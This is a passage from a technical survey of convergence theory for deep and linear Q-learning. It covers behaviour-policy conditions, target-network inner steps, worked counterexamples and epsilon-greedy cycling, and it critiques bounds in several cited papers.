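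The low sample count in the last row depends on a hidden constant. The bound contains 1/(λ₀²T), where λ₀ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the average outer product of the features. Ke and colleagues assume that λ₀ stays above some positive number as the width grows, and give a sufficient condition for problems with finitely many states. But because the eigenvalues have a bounded sum, n state-action pairs with linearly independent features make the smallest eigenvalue at most of order 1/n, and the required number of samples grows at least like n². On a continuous state space, a wider network generally has more nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest one tends to zero, so the assumption fails. Ke and colleagues checked the assumption on small control tasks and found that the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue levelled off with width, but they encoded states individually or on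 a fixed grid, which made the number of distinct inputs finite.

### The condition on the behaviour policy

All three Q-learning theorems restrict the policy that collects the data. Cai and colleagues require a constant ν > 0 such that any two functions Q and Q′ in the linear class satisfy

E[ (Q(s, a) − Q′(s, a))² ] ≥ (γ + ν)² E[ (max_a Q(s, a) − max_a Q′(s, a))² ]

where s and a follow the long-run distribution of the behaviour policy. The maxima matter because they appear in the Bellman targets. Under this condition, T∗ shrinks mean squared differences as well as the largest difference, which makes it compatible with a method that minimises squared error. Cai and colleagues call the condition strong, but know of no weaker one in the literature, even for linear Q-learning. The version in Xu and Gu is similar, and Ke and colleagues relax it only by allowing equality in a strict matrix inequality.

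Xu and Gu describe the condition as keeping the behaviour policy close to the greedy policy, but it must hold for every function in the class, and different functions have different greedy actions. Suppose Q and Q′ differ only in the value of one action, by the same amount in every state, and that this action is greedy under both. The left side of the condition is the action's probability times the squared difference, and the right side is (γ + ν)² times the squared difference, so the behaviour policy must choose that action with probability above γ². If the class allows such a change for each of A actions, each needs a probability above γ², which is possible only if γ < 1/√A.

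This limit is 0.71 for two actions and 0.24 for 18, the largest number in Atari games. The two-state example with γ = 0.5 can satisfy the condition, but an agent with γ = 0.99 cannot if its network can change one action's value separately. DQN has a separate output for each action, which makes such changes easy. A less flexible network might satisfy the condition but often could not represent Q∗. Xu and Gu cite simulations by Chen and colleagues as support for the condition, but those simulations used linear function approximation.

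### What a network with fixed features can learn

The main objection to these proofs is that the network hardly learns any features. Xu and Gu let each layer's weights move by a total distance of order 1/√w, while a hidden layer's random starting weights have a total size of about √w. The relative change is therefore of order 1/w, or 0.2% at the Atari agent's width of 512, and the theorem's depth factor makes it even smaller.

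The network's values also cannot change much. Its gradient has size of order √w, so moving the weights by 1/√w changes the linearised output by at most a constant, however wide the network is. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, entries of Q∗ can reach 100. If the network cannot represent values that large, the approximation error remains large, and Xu and Gu's bound multiplies the mean square of that error by 3/(1 − γ)² = 30,000.

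Cai and colleagues can choose a larger B, and changing the output by 100 requires B to be at least about 100. But with constants set to 1, the term B^{5/2}/w^{1/4} then falls to 1 only when the width w reaches 10²⁰.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the neural tangent kernel cannot explain why nonlinear networks do better than linear function approximation. An Atari network presumably has to learn which arrangements of pixels matter for the score, but the kernel fixes how the network generalises before any reward is observed. The kernel also cannot account for part of the statistical advantage of deep networks, since kernel methods cannot reach the optimal rate on the Besov spaces in Liu and colleagues' regret bound.

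The three theorems also cover algorithms very different from DQN. These algorithms have no target network or replay buffer, learn from a fixed behaviour policy, and use a projection step that DQN lacks. Fan and colleagues' appendix on gradient steps freezes the target, but relies on the same near-linearity.

### Starting close to a solution

Zhang and colleagues avoid extreme width and let the features change. They assume realizability, meaning that some weights θ∗ represent Q∗ exactly, and start training close to θ∗. (As written, the assumption requires zero Bellman error only on the state-action pairs that the optimal policy visits, which would leave other values undetermined. The theorem nevertheless treats the network at θ∗ as Q∗ everywhere.)

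In each outer round k of the double-loop DQN, the agent collects a buffer of N new transitions with an epsilon-greedy policy. The inner loop takes M gradient steps with momentum on independent minibatches.

The proof compares the sampled gradients with those of an idealised loss that has its minimum at θ∗. Near θ∗ this loss is convex, so gradient descent moves towards θ∗ as long as the two gradients are similar enough. Let D_k be the distance between the weights at the start of round k and θ∗, and let p_k be the fraction of greedy actions that are not optimal. With A actions and unspecified positive constants a and b, the result for one round is

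D_{k+1} ≤ (1 − aε_k) γ D_k + [ p_k + (1 − p_k)ε_k ] · A R_max / ((1 − γ) b√N)

This has the same form as the earlier recursion E_{k+1} ≤ γE_k + η_k, but it measures distance between weights instead of values. The expression in square brackets is the fraction of actions in the data that differ from the optimal ones, counting every random action as different. A larger buffer reduces the effect of this mismatch.

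### Limits on epsilon and the speed of convergence

The second term must be small enough for the distance to shrink. If we ignore the helpful factor 1 − aε_k, this gives an upper limit on exploration:

p_k + (1 − p_k)ε_k ≤ (1 − γ)² b√N D_k / (A R_max)

The limit falls as the weights approach θ∗, which is the argument for lowering ε during training. When the weights are far from θ∗, the Bellman update corrects a large error, and this outweighs the harm from many random actions. The correction shrinks as the weights get closer, until the same number of random actions would do more harm than the update does good.

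If the schedule keeps the left side at a fraction c of the right, the recursion becomes

D_{k+1} ≤ (γ + c(1 − γ)) D_k

A larger c means more exploration and slower convergence. At γ = 0.99, halving the distance takes 69 rounds when c is close to 0 and 138 when c = 0.5, and at c = 1 the bound guarantees no progress. (Zhang and colleagues print the range of c as 0 to (1 − γ)². With c on that scale, substituting their schedule into the one-round inequality gives γ + c/(1 − γ) instead.)

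More exploration also lets training start farther from the solution. The region in which the one-round inequality holds has a radius proportional to

1 − (1 − aε_k)/(b√N)

so it grows with ε. An intuitive reason is that a network with a wrong greedy action needs random actions to see the alternatives. Requiring the current weights to lie inside the region gives the lower limit on ε. If we measure D_k as a fraction of the largest possible radius, Zhang and colleagues' limit is roughly ε_k ≥ 1 − b√N(1 − D_k).

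For a realistic buffer, the gain in radius is tiny. With N = 1,000,000 and constants set to 1, raising ε from 0 to 1 increases the expression above from 0.999 to 1. The lower limit on ε is positive only when D_k exceeds 0.999. The theorem includes this trade-off, but exploration slows convergence much more than it enlarges the region.

### The final error and the sample complexity

As ε approaches zero, the distance stops shrinking once the Bellman contraction balances the remaining mismatch. If p is an upper bound on the fraction of wrong greedy actions, then setting D_{k+1} = D_k in the one-round inequality gives a final error of

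p A R_max / ((1 − γ)² b√N)

Up to another constant, this also bounds the largest error of the Q-function. Reaching this bound takes about ln N/ln(1/γ) rounds, or 1,375 for N = 1,000,000 and γ = 0.99. Unlike the rates of Fan and colleagues, the 1/√N rate does not worsen as the input dimension grows, because realizability reduces the problem to finding finitely many weights.

To find the buffer size needed for an error of δ, we set the expression equal to δ and solve for N:

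N = p² A² R_max² / ((1 − γ)⁴ b² δ²)

The corollary in the paper instead has (1 − γ)⁴ in the numerator and p without the square. At γ = 0.99, moving (1 − γ)⁴ from the denominator to the numerator changes the result by a factor of 10¹⁶. For p = 0.1, four actions, R_max = 1, δ = 1 and b = 1, the inversion gives 16 million transitions. The same part of the printed formula gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, before factors for the network's size and the number of rounds. The printed version would also imply that tasks with longer horizons are easier, but Zhang and colleagues write that a smaller γ makes Q∗ easier to learn.

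The 16 million transitions are for one outer round. The data in each round must follow the current policy's distribution, so the agent has to refill the buffer about ln N/(1 − γ) times. This multiplies the total by another factor of 1/(1 − γ), up to logarithms.

### Gaps in the one-round inequality

The one-round inequality omits sampling noise. Suppose training has reached θ∗, the greedy policy is optimal and ε is zero. The right side is then zero, so the next round must return exactly θ∗. But if transitions are random, the targets still vary around their mean, and a fit to N of them is typically off by an amount of order 1/√N. Although the theorem allows random transitions, the inequality can therefore hold in general only when rewards and transitions are deterministic, as in Atari games.

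The same omission affects a corollary in which the greedy policy improves during training. If p_k shrinks in proportion to D_k^α for some α below 1, the final error falls as N^{−1/(2(1−α))}, which is faster than 1/√N. If p_k shrinks in proportion to D_k itself, the corollary implies an error of exactly zero from a finite buffer, which no method can guarantee when the targets are noisy.

The factor γ also needs more justification. T∗ shrinks the largest difference in value by a factor of γ, but regression minimises a mean square, and the recursion tracks distances between weights. Cai and colleagues needed their strong condition on the behaviour policy to get a contraction in mean square, and Zhang and colleagues' theorem has no comparable condition. Starting close to the solution does not remove the need for such a condition, because linear Q-learning can diverge and a linear model behaves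 the same way at every distance from its solution.

A third problem concerns the curvature of the loss at θ∗. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a constant ρ, the smallest mean squared change in the network's output, to first order, over all unit steps in weight space. The radius of the convergence region is proportional to ρ, and the required buffer size to 1/ρ². They state that ρ has a positive lower bound, but ρ as defined is zero for a ReLU network with two or more hidden layers. In such a network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged for every input, so the loss has no curvature in some directions. The convergence region then has zero radius, and the required buffer is infinite. Ignoring directions that do not affect the output, as Ke and colleagues do for the linear model, might fix this. The problem does not arise with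 one hidden layer, because the output weights are fixed.

### Reviewers' objections and the replies

In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues discuss several objections from anonymous reviewers, including one reviewer's worry that the starting condition demands too good an initial policy. They reply that the condition concerns the optimisation of a non-convex loss, while p₀ separately measures the quality of the initial policy. With a large enough buffer, p₀ can be close to 1, so they consider their assumption about the initial policy minimal.

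The two conditions are less separate than this reply suggests. By the paper's estimate, the largest error in the Q-function is proportional to the weights' distance from θ∗. Starting weights very close to θ∗ so already give nearly correct values, and the greedy policy can be wrong only where the best actions are nearly tied.

The required distance is also extremely small, at most of order ρ‖θ∗‖/w for a network of width w. With one hidden layer, whose outputs the network averages, each unit's weights affect the output by a factor of at most 1/w, so ρ is at most 1/w². The starting weights must then lie within about ‖θ∗‖/w³ of the solution, or one part in 134 million for w = 512. Weights of zero are ‖θ∗‖ away, and random weights are usually farther. The buffer condition requires at least on the order of w³/ρ² transitions, which is w⁷, or about 9 × 10¹⁸ at the same width. Zhang and colleagues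 defend the closeness condition as the state of the art for optimising deep networks, but that does not explain how training from random weights would get that close.

Reviewers also pointed out that the schedule for ε depends on D_k, which the agent does not know. In reply, Zhang and colleagues replaced D_k with its bound from the theorem, (γ + c(1 − γ))^k D₀, and added a small positive floor for ε. The agent would still need to know D₀, p and the constant b. They suggest estimating p from data collected with the initial greedy policy, but the agent can't count the wrong actions without knowing the optimal ones. In their Pong experiments, they simply lowered ε geometrically from 1 to 0.01.

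Another objection was that the corollary about an improving policy assumes something about the path that training takes. Zhang and colleagues answer that this assumption follows from a condition that does not involve time. The condition is that, near θ∗, the current and optimal action probabilities differ by at most a constant times the distance between the current weights and θ∗. This is very restrictive for greedy policies, because their action probabilities are 0 or 1, so close to θ∗ the condition allows no change of action in any state. The corollary needs the condition to hold only on average, which is possible if near-ties between actions are rare.

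The theorem therefore supports lowering ε gradually, but it does not provide a usable schedule. If p is negligible, c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, reducing ε tenfold takes about 460 outer rounds. The 2015 Atari agent reduced ε tenfold in either 6 or 100 rounds, depending on how one reads the refresh interval, and then kept it constant.

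## From one gradient step to a full value-iteration update

The convergence proofs for networks leave largely open how many gradient steps, M, to take towards each frozen target. For tables and linear functions, one can work out how M steps differ from a complete regression. Extra steps only make each round more accurate in a table, but with linear functions they can also turn convergence into divergence, or the reverse.

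### Inner steps in a table

The earlier recursion limits the largest error E_k at the start of round k in terms of the inner-loop error η_k:

E_{k+1} ≤ γE_k + η_k

Weissmann and colleagues bound η_k for stochastic gradient descent. They assume that every state-action pair has a probability of at least ξ at every step. The step size starts at 1 in each round and then decays in inverse proportion to the number of steps. After M steps,

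η_k ≤ (√c₁ · E_k + √c₂) / √M

where c₁ and c₂ depend on ξ, the number of state-action pairs, the noise in the rewards and the size of Q∗. The sampling assumption is stricter than it looks. An agent in state A cannot update an entry for state B in the same step, so an ordinary trajectory violates it, even with epsilon-greedy exploration. Weissmann and colleagues suggest that it might be enough to visit every pair once on average within a fixed window, but their theorem uses the stricter version.

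The recursion shows why updates can be crude in early rounds. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the inner-loop error is 5 in every round. When the error is 200, the contraction subtracts 20 and the inner loop adds 5, so the bound falls to 185. When the error is 50, the contraction subtracts only 5, which the inner loop adds back, so further rounds don't lower the bound unless the inner loop becomes more accurate. A constant M therefore leaves an error that more rounds can't remove, and this error shrinks only as 1/√M as M increases. Setting M high enough for the last rounds wastes samples in the early ones.

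### How fast M should grow

Let μ be a number between γ and 1 such that γ + √(c₁/M) ≤ μ in every round. An inner-loop error from round j then shrinks by a factor of μ in each later round, and after N rounds it contributes

μ^{N−1−j} · √(c₂/M_j)

to the final error. An extra step in round j reduces this contribution by an amount proportional to μ^{N−1−j} M_j^{−3/2}. In the cheapest schedule, an extra step is equally useful in every round, so M_j must grow in proportion to μ^{−2j/3}.

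Weissmann and colleagues summarise this as growth of order γ^{−2k/3}, which doubles M about every 10 rounds at γ = 0.9. Their detailed theorem is more cautious. It sets μ to (1 + γ)/2, or 0.95 in this case, and M then doubles about every 20 rounds. To reach an expected error of ε, the best constant M requires a number of samples of order

log(1/((1 − γ)ε)) / (ξ²(1 − γ)⁵ε²)

when γ is close to 1. The growing schedule removes the logarithm, because the last round dominates its cost and the earlier rounds add up to a geometric series.

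In practice the logarithm is a small factor. At γ = 0.9, reducing the starting error a thousandfold takes 149 rounds under the theorem's settings, and M grows by a factor of about 160 over the run. Keeping M constant takes 2.3 times as many samples in total, or 4.3 times as many for a millionfold reduction.

Both bounds are very loose for easy problems. To reduce the largest error from 8 to 1 in the original two-state example with uniform sampling, the theorem requires about 2.6 million updates with a constant M and about 2.2 million with a growing M. Every transition is deterministic, so a single update with step size 1 makes an entry exact. Three exact rounds, which take about 25 random updates on average, achieve the same reduction. The bounds are larger because they also cover noisy problems.

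Lee and He (2020), in *Periodic Q-Learning*, had already analysed tabular Q-learning with a periodically refreshed target and a constant M. Weissmann and colleagues report that, under uniform sampling, this earlier bound grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, whereas theirs grows with the square. For 1,000 pairs, their bound is smaller by a factor of about 1,000, ignoring constants. Lee and He also concluded that freezing the target gives a better sample complexity than standard Q-learning, but they compared upper bounds, which does not establish that standard Q-learning needs more samples.

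The same caution applies to the claim by Weissmann and colleagues that a constant M is provably suboptimal. They prove that no constant schedule does better under their error bound, but they have no matching lower bound on the algorithm's actual error. Geometric growth is not necessary for convergence. Their results guarantee convergence whenever the sum of 1/√M_k over all rounds is finite, as it is for M_k = k³.

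Progress depends on the accuracy η_k rather than on M, so they also propose refreshing the target as soon as an estimate of η_k falls below a threshold, which would avoid choosing a schedule in advance. For the geometric schedule, they add DQN runs on the control task Lunar Lander.

### The exact update for linear functions

Unlike a table, which has a separate weight for each entry, a linear Q-function shares weights between state-action pairs, so fitting one value changes others. Its outer rounds still have an exact formula if the agent evaluates a fixed policy, because the target then contains no maximum. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) is an early study of this setting, with a finite number of stochastic gradient steps for each frozen target. Its analysis allows for a stated error in each round, but its bounds cover only data from the policy under evaluation.

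Let φ be the feature vector of the current state-action pair and φ′ that of the next pair, and let Q_θ = φ · θ. (From here on, a is the step size, and S and C are matrices.) The update depends on three averages over the data:

- S = E[φφᵀ], the feature covariance
- C = γE[φφ′ᵀ], the discounted cross-covariance between current and next features
- b = E[rφ], the average product of reward and features

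With the target frozen at θ⁻, one expected gradient step changes θ to θ − a(Sθ − Cθ⁻ − b). A complete regression returns θ_full = S⁻¹(Cθ⁻ + b), assuming S has an inverse. Each gradient step multiplies the distance to θ_full by I − aS. The inner loop starts at θ⁻, so after M steps

θ_new = θ_full + (I − aS)^M (θ⁻ − θ_full)

The solution θ∗ satisfies (S − C)θ∗ = b, which means that a complete regression leaves it unchanged. Subtracting θ∗ from both sides shows that one outer round multiplies the error θ⁻ − θ∗ by the matrix

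(I − aS)^M + (I − (I − aS)^M) S⁻¹C

For M = 1, this matrix reduces to I − a(S − C), the matrix for temporal-difference learning. As M grows, it approaches S⁻¹C, the matrix for a full update, provided a is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of S. If the solution is unique, the method converges from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of this matrix have absolute value below 1.

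Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, describe all three updates as one iterative method for solving (S − C)θ = b. The method measures how far the current weights are from satisfying the equation, multiplies this residual by a matrix, and adds the result to the weights. Numerical analysts call the multiplying matrix a preconditioner. One-step updates use aI, full updates use S⁻¹, and M-step updates use

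a · [I + (I − aS) + … + (I − aS)^{M−1}]

The choice of M affects both how far the weights move and in which direction. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, the inner loop completes a fraction 1 − (1 − aλ)^M of the regression. With a = 0.001 and M = 10,000, this is nearly all of it for λ = 1, 63% for λ = 0.1 and 10% for λ = 0.01. A single round can therefore be close to a full regression in directions with large eigenvalues and close to one long gradient step in directions with small ones.

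### Too many inner steps

One example has zero reward and a single weight w, whose correct value is zero. The feature is 1 at the state-action pair in the data and −2 at the next pair, which is not in the data. When γ = 0.75, S is 1 and C is 0.75 × 1 × (−2) = −1.5.

At a step size of 0.1, one gradient step multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.1 × (1 + 1.5) = 0.75, so it converges to zero. A full update multiplies the weight by −1.5, so it diverges. For M inner steps, the factor is

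−1.5 + 2.5 × 0.9^M

| Inner steps M | Factor per outer round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | Converges |
| 5 | −0.024 | Converges |
| 10 | −0.628 | Converges |
| 15 | −0.985 | Converges |
| 16 | −1.037 | Diverges |
| No limit | −1.500 | Diverges |

The full update overshoots because its target is out of date. When w = 1, the next pair has value −2 and the target is −1.5. As w falls towards zero, the correct target rises towards zero, but the frozen target stays at −1.5 and pulls the weight past the solution. Refreshing the target more often prevents the overshoot. Freezing is still useful with M = 5, because one round reduces the error to 2.4% of its starting size, while five separate one-step updates reduce it to 24%.

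A smaller step size allows more inner steps. At a = 0.01, the method converges up to M = 160. Wu and colleagues prove that if one-step updates converge for some step size, then M-step updates converge for any finite M with a small enough step size. The largest step size that works can shrink to zero as M grows, so convergence of the one-step method does not guarantee convergence of the full update.

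If the next feature is 2 instead of −2, the factor becomes 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.9^M, which exceeds 1 for every M.

### Too few inner steps

A problem with two weights shows the opposite behaviour. Let

S = diag(1, 0.1) and S⁻¹C = [[2, 2], [−2, −2]]

where each inner bracket is one row of the matrix. An error of (1, 0) becomes (2, −2) after one full update and (0, 0) after the next. The square of S⁻¹C is zero, so the full update reaches the solution within two rounds from any start, even though the error can grow in the first.

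For one-step updates, the relevant matrix is

S − C = [[−1, −2], [0.2, 0.3]]

The eigenvalues of S − C are −0.2 and −0.5, so those of I − a(S − C) are 1 + 0.2a and 1 + 0.5a. Both exceed 1 for every positive step size a, so the weights diverge.

Training fails here because the features differ in scale. The full update relies on changes in the two weights that cancel one round later. One-step updates move the second weight only a tenth as fast as the cancellation requires, so the first weight grows without bound. At a = 0.1, the method diverges for every M up to 68 and converges from M = 69. At the same step size, the one-weight problem converges only if M is at most 15, so training would diverge for every M if S and C contained both problems as separate blocks.

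Neither convergence result therefore implies the other. Wu and colleagues give numerical counterexamples in both directions, with three state-action pairs, two features, γ = 0.8 and data that contain every pair. In their first problem, one-step updates converge, but the full update has an eigenvalue of −1.011 and diverges slowly by overshooting. At a step size of 1, this instability appears only once M exceeds about 1,260, so a short run with a moderate M would not reveal it.

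Wu and colleagues find that, if the solution is unique, the full update converges if and only if, for every step size below the inner loop's limit, the method converges for all sufficiently large M. How large M must be depends on the problem, as the threshold of 69 illustrates.

They also warn that more inner steps can cause divergence when features are linearly dependent, because part of the preconditioner then grows in proportion to M. But that part acts only in directions perpendicular to every feature vector in the data, and each gradient step is a combination of those vectors, so it has no effect on the weights. Nearly dependent features are a more plausible source of trouble, because they give S a small eigenvalue and S⁻¹ then amplifies errors along the corresponding eigenvector.

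### Data for which every M converges

Neither failure can occur if, for every nonzero weight vector, γ times the root-mean-square value at the next pairs is smaller than the root-mean-square value at the pairs in the data. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, use this condition to prove that one-step updates are stable.

It also covers full updates and M-step updates. A full update fits the discounted next values, and a least-squares fit cannot have a larger root mean square than its targets, so the error shrinks. If a is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of S, the error of an M-step update also shrinks, measured in the norm given by the inverse of the update's preconditioner.

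The condition holds when the data follow the long-run distribution of the policy under evaluation, because current and next pairs then have the same distribution and the discount makes the update a contraction. It fails in the one-weight problem, where the next value is twice the current one and the discount is 0.75, because 0.75 × 2 exceeds 1. DQN's replay data come from older, partly random policies, so the condition is not guaranteed to hold there. Cai and colleagues place a strong condition on the behaviour policy, which is a version of this one for Q-learning, where the maximum over actions replaces the value of a fixed next action.

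### When freezing the target stabilises learning

Fellows and colleagues extend the comparison to nonlinear functions, still for the evaluation of a fixed policy. Let F be the largest factor by which a full update can multiply the distance to the solution, and G the corresponding factor for a one-step update. Let λ be the smallest curvature of the regression loss. For a small enough step size, the expected distance after one round is at most

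(1 − aλ)^{M−1} (G + F) + F

times the previous distance, plus a term for sampling noise. If F is below 1, a large enough M brings the whole expression below 1, even when G is above 1 and one-step learning diverges. If F is 1 or more, the theorem cannot establish convergence for any M.

The necessary M depends heavily on the curvature. With F = 0.85, G = 1.5 and a = 0.1, the bound requires M = 28 for λ = 1, but about 2,750 for λ = 0.01. The bound always improves as M grows, so it cannot be used to find an intermediate M at which learning is fastest.

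Freezing the target stops helping if the step size a tends to zero while M stays fixed. For small a, the outer-round matrix is close to I − aM(S − C), the matrix for a one-step update with step size aM. In the two-weight problem, reducing a from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the smallest M for which the weights converge from 69 to about 690. But at a fixed step size, sampling noise keeps the weights from converging exactly to the solution. Fellows and colleagues suggest holding the step size constant until progress stops and then reducing it. The two-weight problem shows that M may have to increase at the same time.

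Wu and colleagues test the theory on Baird's counterexample, a standard problem in which one-step learning diverges. All rewards are zero, the data cover every state equally, and the policy under evaluation always moves to one state and stays there. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.01, the weights diverge for M = 1, 5 and 10 and converge for M of 500 or more. They note that the features of different states are linearly independent in this problem. A full update can therefore fit every target exactly, so it is equivalent to tabular value iteration, which converges because the Bellman operator is a contraction.

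Fellows and colleagues also claim that regularisation can make the full update stable in any problem without moving the solution, so that a and M alone decide whether learning converges. The one-weight problem with a next feature of 2 is a counterexample, with S = 1 and C = 1.5. Their regularisation changes the curvature from 1 to some h, and it must also change C to h + 0.5 to leave the one-step update unchanged. A full update then multiplies the weight by (h + 0.5)/h, which exceeds 1 for every positive h. Some negative values of h bring the factor below 1 in absolute value, but then the inner loop diverges because its loss has no minimum.

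### The maximum over actions

In Q-learning, the next action is the greedy one, so C depends on the current weights. While the greedy policy stays the same, the update is linear and the formula above applies. When a greedy action changes, the update uses a different matrix.

Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation*, compare linear Q-learning with approximate value iteration, the full update with the maximum included. They prove convergence for each under a condition that must hold for every greedy policy. For Q-learning, each diagonal entry of C − S must be negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. For full updates, the absolute values of the entries in each row of S⁻¹C must sum to less than 1. The two conditions coincide when S is diagonal and C has no negative diagonal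 entries, as in the tabular case. Neither condition is necessary for convergence.

For general features the methods can again disagree. Lim and Lee construct two problems, each with two states, two actions and two features.

- In one, Q-learning converges to the only solution, but the full update has a spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) of about 1.08 there. The eigenvalue is negative, so the full update overshoots as it does in the one-weight problem.
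- In the other, the full update converges, but Q-learning moves away from the solution even when it starts close by.

These results use a fixed behaviour policy. Lim and Lee treat epsilon-greedy behaviour separately because it can make solutions appear or vanish. Even with a fixed policy, convergence does not guarantee a good result. One of their problems has two solutions, and Q-learning can converge to the one with the worse greedy policy.

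Adding a penalty on large weights restores convergence but changes the solution. Lim and Lee show that a coefficient above 3 is enough for convergence if the features are suitably scaled. For a single state with feature 1, a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the true value is 100, but a coefficient of 3 reduces the learned value to 1/3.01, or about 0.33.

Checking the eigenvalues for each greedy policy separately does not prove convergence. For example, applying either [[0, 2], [0, 0]] or [[0, 0], [2, 0]] twice gives zero, but alternating between them doubles some errors at every step. The relevant quantity is the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth rate over all possible sequences of the matrices.

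*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) uses it to prove that periodic target updates can make linear Q-learning converge to its exact solution, under explicit conditions on the matrices and step size. The result also covers soft updates, which move the target a small fraction of the way towards the current weights at each step. The main analysis is deterministic, and an additional step handles sampling noise. The conditions are hard to check directly in large problems. For example, with 100 states and four actions there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, each of which may contribute a matrix.

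### From linear functions to deep networks

The counterexamples carry over to networks because a network with every layer frozen except the last is a linear function. Therefore, neither a larger nor a smaller M always makes deep Q-learning more stable. The recommendation to increase M geometrically is sound for tables, but in the one-weight problem at a = 0.1, a growing schedule would start to diverge once M passed 15.

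With a network, the inner-loop error η_k may also stay large however long the inner loop runs, because more inner steps cannot correct values that the data do not cover. In the one-weight problem, the regression becomes exact on the data, but the error at the next pair grows from round to round.

Close to a solution, a network with smooth activation functions behaves approximately like a linear function whose features are the gradients of its output. The outer-round matrix then describes local stability, with an extra curvature term if the network cannot fit its targets exactly. A network with enough weights to fit the targets at every state-action pair would be stable for large M, as in Baird's counterexample. But DQN's buffer contains only some of these pairs, and the values at new next states depend on how the network generalises.

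The theorem by Fellows and colleagues covers nonlinear functions directly. But like the theorem by Zhang and colleagues, it requires positive curvature in every direction, which deep ReLU networks lack. It also requires the weights to stay in a region where the full update is stable, and it applies to policy evaluation rather than to Q-learning with a changing greedy policy.

The newer results leave these gaps open. Wu and colleagues and Lim and Lee leave nonlinear functions to future work, and Lee's proof is for linear Q-learning. Weissmann and colleagues also identify the optimiser as an open problem. Their inner-loop theorem covers plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size that restarts each round, whereas DQN implementations commonly use Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to past gradients. This rescaling changes the preconditioner, so it would also change the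 thresholds for M in the linear examples.

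## Counterexamples and long-run behaviour under epsilon-greedy policies

The linear examples in the previous section kept the data distribution fixed. An epsilon-greedy agent changes it during training, sometimes abruptly. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the action with the higher estimate 95% of the time. If the other action's estimate becomes even slightly higher, the agent takes the first action only 5% of the time. The average update depends on how often each state-action pair appears in the data, so it also jumps whenever the greedy action changes. The Bellman target does not jump, because the maximum of two estimates changes continuously as one overtakes the other.

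With a Q-table, the jump affects only how quickly each entry moves towards its target. When state-action pairs share weights, the jump can also change the direction of the update. The agent may then settle on a bad policy or switch between policies forever, even if its weights stay bounded.

### Two stable fits in a one-state problem

One state, two actions and one weight are enough to show both outcomes. Suppose there is no future reward, so Q∗ is just the reward of each action. The estimates are θ for action 1 and 2θ for action 2. Action 2 is therefore greedy when θ is positive, and action 1 when θ is negative. If a share p of the data comes from action 2, least squares gives

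θ = [(1 − p) r₁ + 2p r₂] / (1 + 3p)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. At ε = 0.1, p is 0.95 when action 2 is greedy and 0.05 when it is not.

In the trap example, action 1 has reward −1 and action 2 has reward 1. If θ starts out positive, the agent mostly takes action 2, and the regression gives θ = 1.85/3.85 ≈ 0.48. This is also positive, so the agent continues to favour action 2. If θ starts out negative, the regression gives θ = −0.85/1.15 ≈ −0.74. The estimated values of actions 1 and 2 are then −0.74 and −1.48, so the worse action looks better.

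At the bad fit, the agent still tries action 2 in 5% of its steps and receives a reward of 1 each time. Raising θ would improve the fit to these samples but worsen the fit to the far more numerous samples of action 1. More data from the same policy cannot change this trade-off. The agent earns −0.9 per step on average, compared with 0.9 at the good fit.

### A problem with no stable fit

In the cycling example, the rewards are reversed, so action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives −1. If θ is positive, the regression gives −0.48, which makes action 1 greedy. If θ is negative, it gives 0.74, which makes action 2 greedy. Each fit switches the greedy action, so fitted Q-iteration with fresh data in every round alternates between −0.48 and 0.74 forever, and its average reward is zero. An epsilon-greedy agent that always preferred action 1 would average 0.9.

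Keeping all past data in the buffer damps the swings. When action 2 makes up less than a third of the buffer, the regression gives a positive θ, so action 2 becomes greedy and its share rises. When its share exceeds a third, θ turns negative and the share falls. In the long run, the share approaches one third and θ approaches zero. About 31% of the samples then come from rounds in which action 2 was greedy. The average reward rises from zero to 1/3, but the greedy action keeps switching indefinitely.

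A finite buffer has a similar effect. If it holds 25 rounds of equal size, which is the lower of the two estimates for the 2015 Atari agent, θ eventually stays between −0.007 and 0.049. On a training curve, θ would look almost converged, although it provides almost no information about the true rewards of 1 and −1.

### What epsilon, replay and shared weights contribute

Enough exploration removes the bad fit in the trap example. The bad fit exists only if action 2 makes up less than a third of the data while action 1 is greedy, which requires ε < 2/3. With a higher ε, θ becomes positive from any starting value. The agent can then lower ε and keep the good fit, because θ stays positive.

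The cycling example has the same threshold, ε = 2/3, but there the benefit of exceeding it is temporary. Above the threshold, a stable fit exists in which the greedy action is the best one; at ε = 0.8, θ settles at −0.09. When ε falls below 2/3 again, this fit disappears and the switching resumes.

Replay can help an agent avoid the bad fit if the buffer starts with data from random actions. Half of the data then come from action 2, and the first regression gives θ = 0.2, which leads to the good fit. The 2015 Atari agent also started with random play. But if the agent collected all the stored data under the bad fit, replaying them gives −0.74 again.

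Both problems arise because the two actions share a weight. With a separate weight for each action, regression recovers both rewards exactly for any positive ε, regardless of the proportions of the two actions in the data.

### Differential inclusions

Proofs about small gradient steps usually replace the sequence of weights with the solution of an ordinary differential equation, in which the weights move continuously in the direction of the average update. This fails where the direction jumps. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, illustrate the failure with a one-line example from control theory:

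f(θ) = −1 if θ > 0, and f(θ) = +1 if θ ≤ 0

An algorithm that follows f with shrinking steps approaches zero, but the differential equation has no solution that starts at zero. The weight cannot stay at zero because f(0) is +1, not 0. It cannot move right either, because it would immediately enter the region where f is −1, which points left.

A differential inclusion allows a set of directions at each point instead of a single one. In the example, the set is {−1} to the right of zero, {+1} to the left, and the interval from −1 to 1 at zero. This interval contains 0, so a solution can stay at zero.

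For linear Q-learning, Gopalan and Thoppe divide the weight space into regions within which the greedy policy is constant. In the notation of the previous section, the average update inside a region points in the direction

b − (S − C)θ

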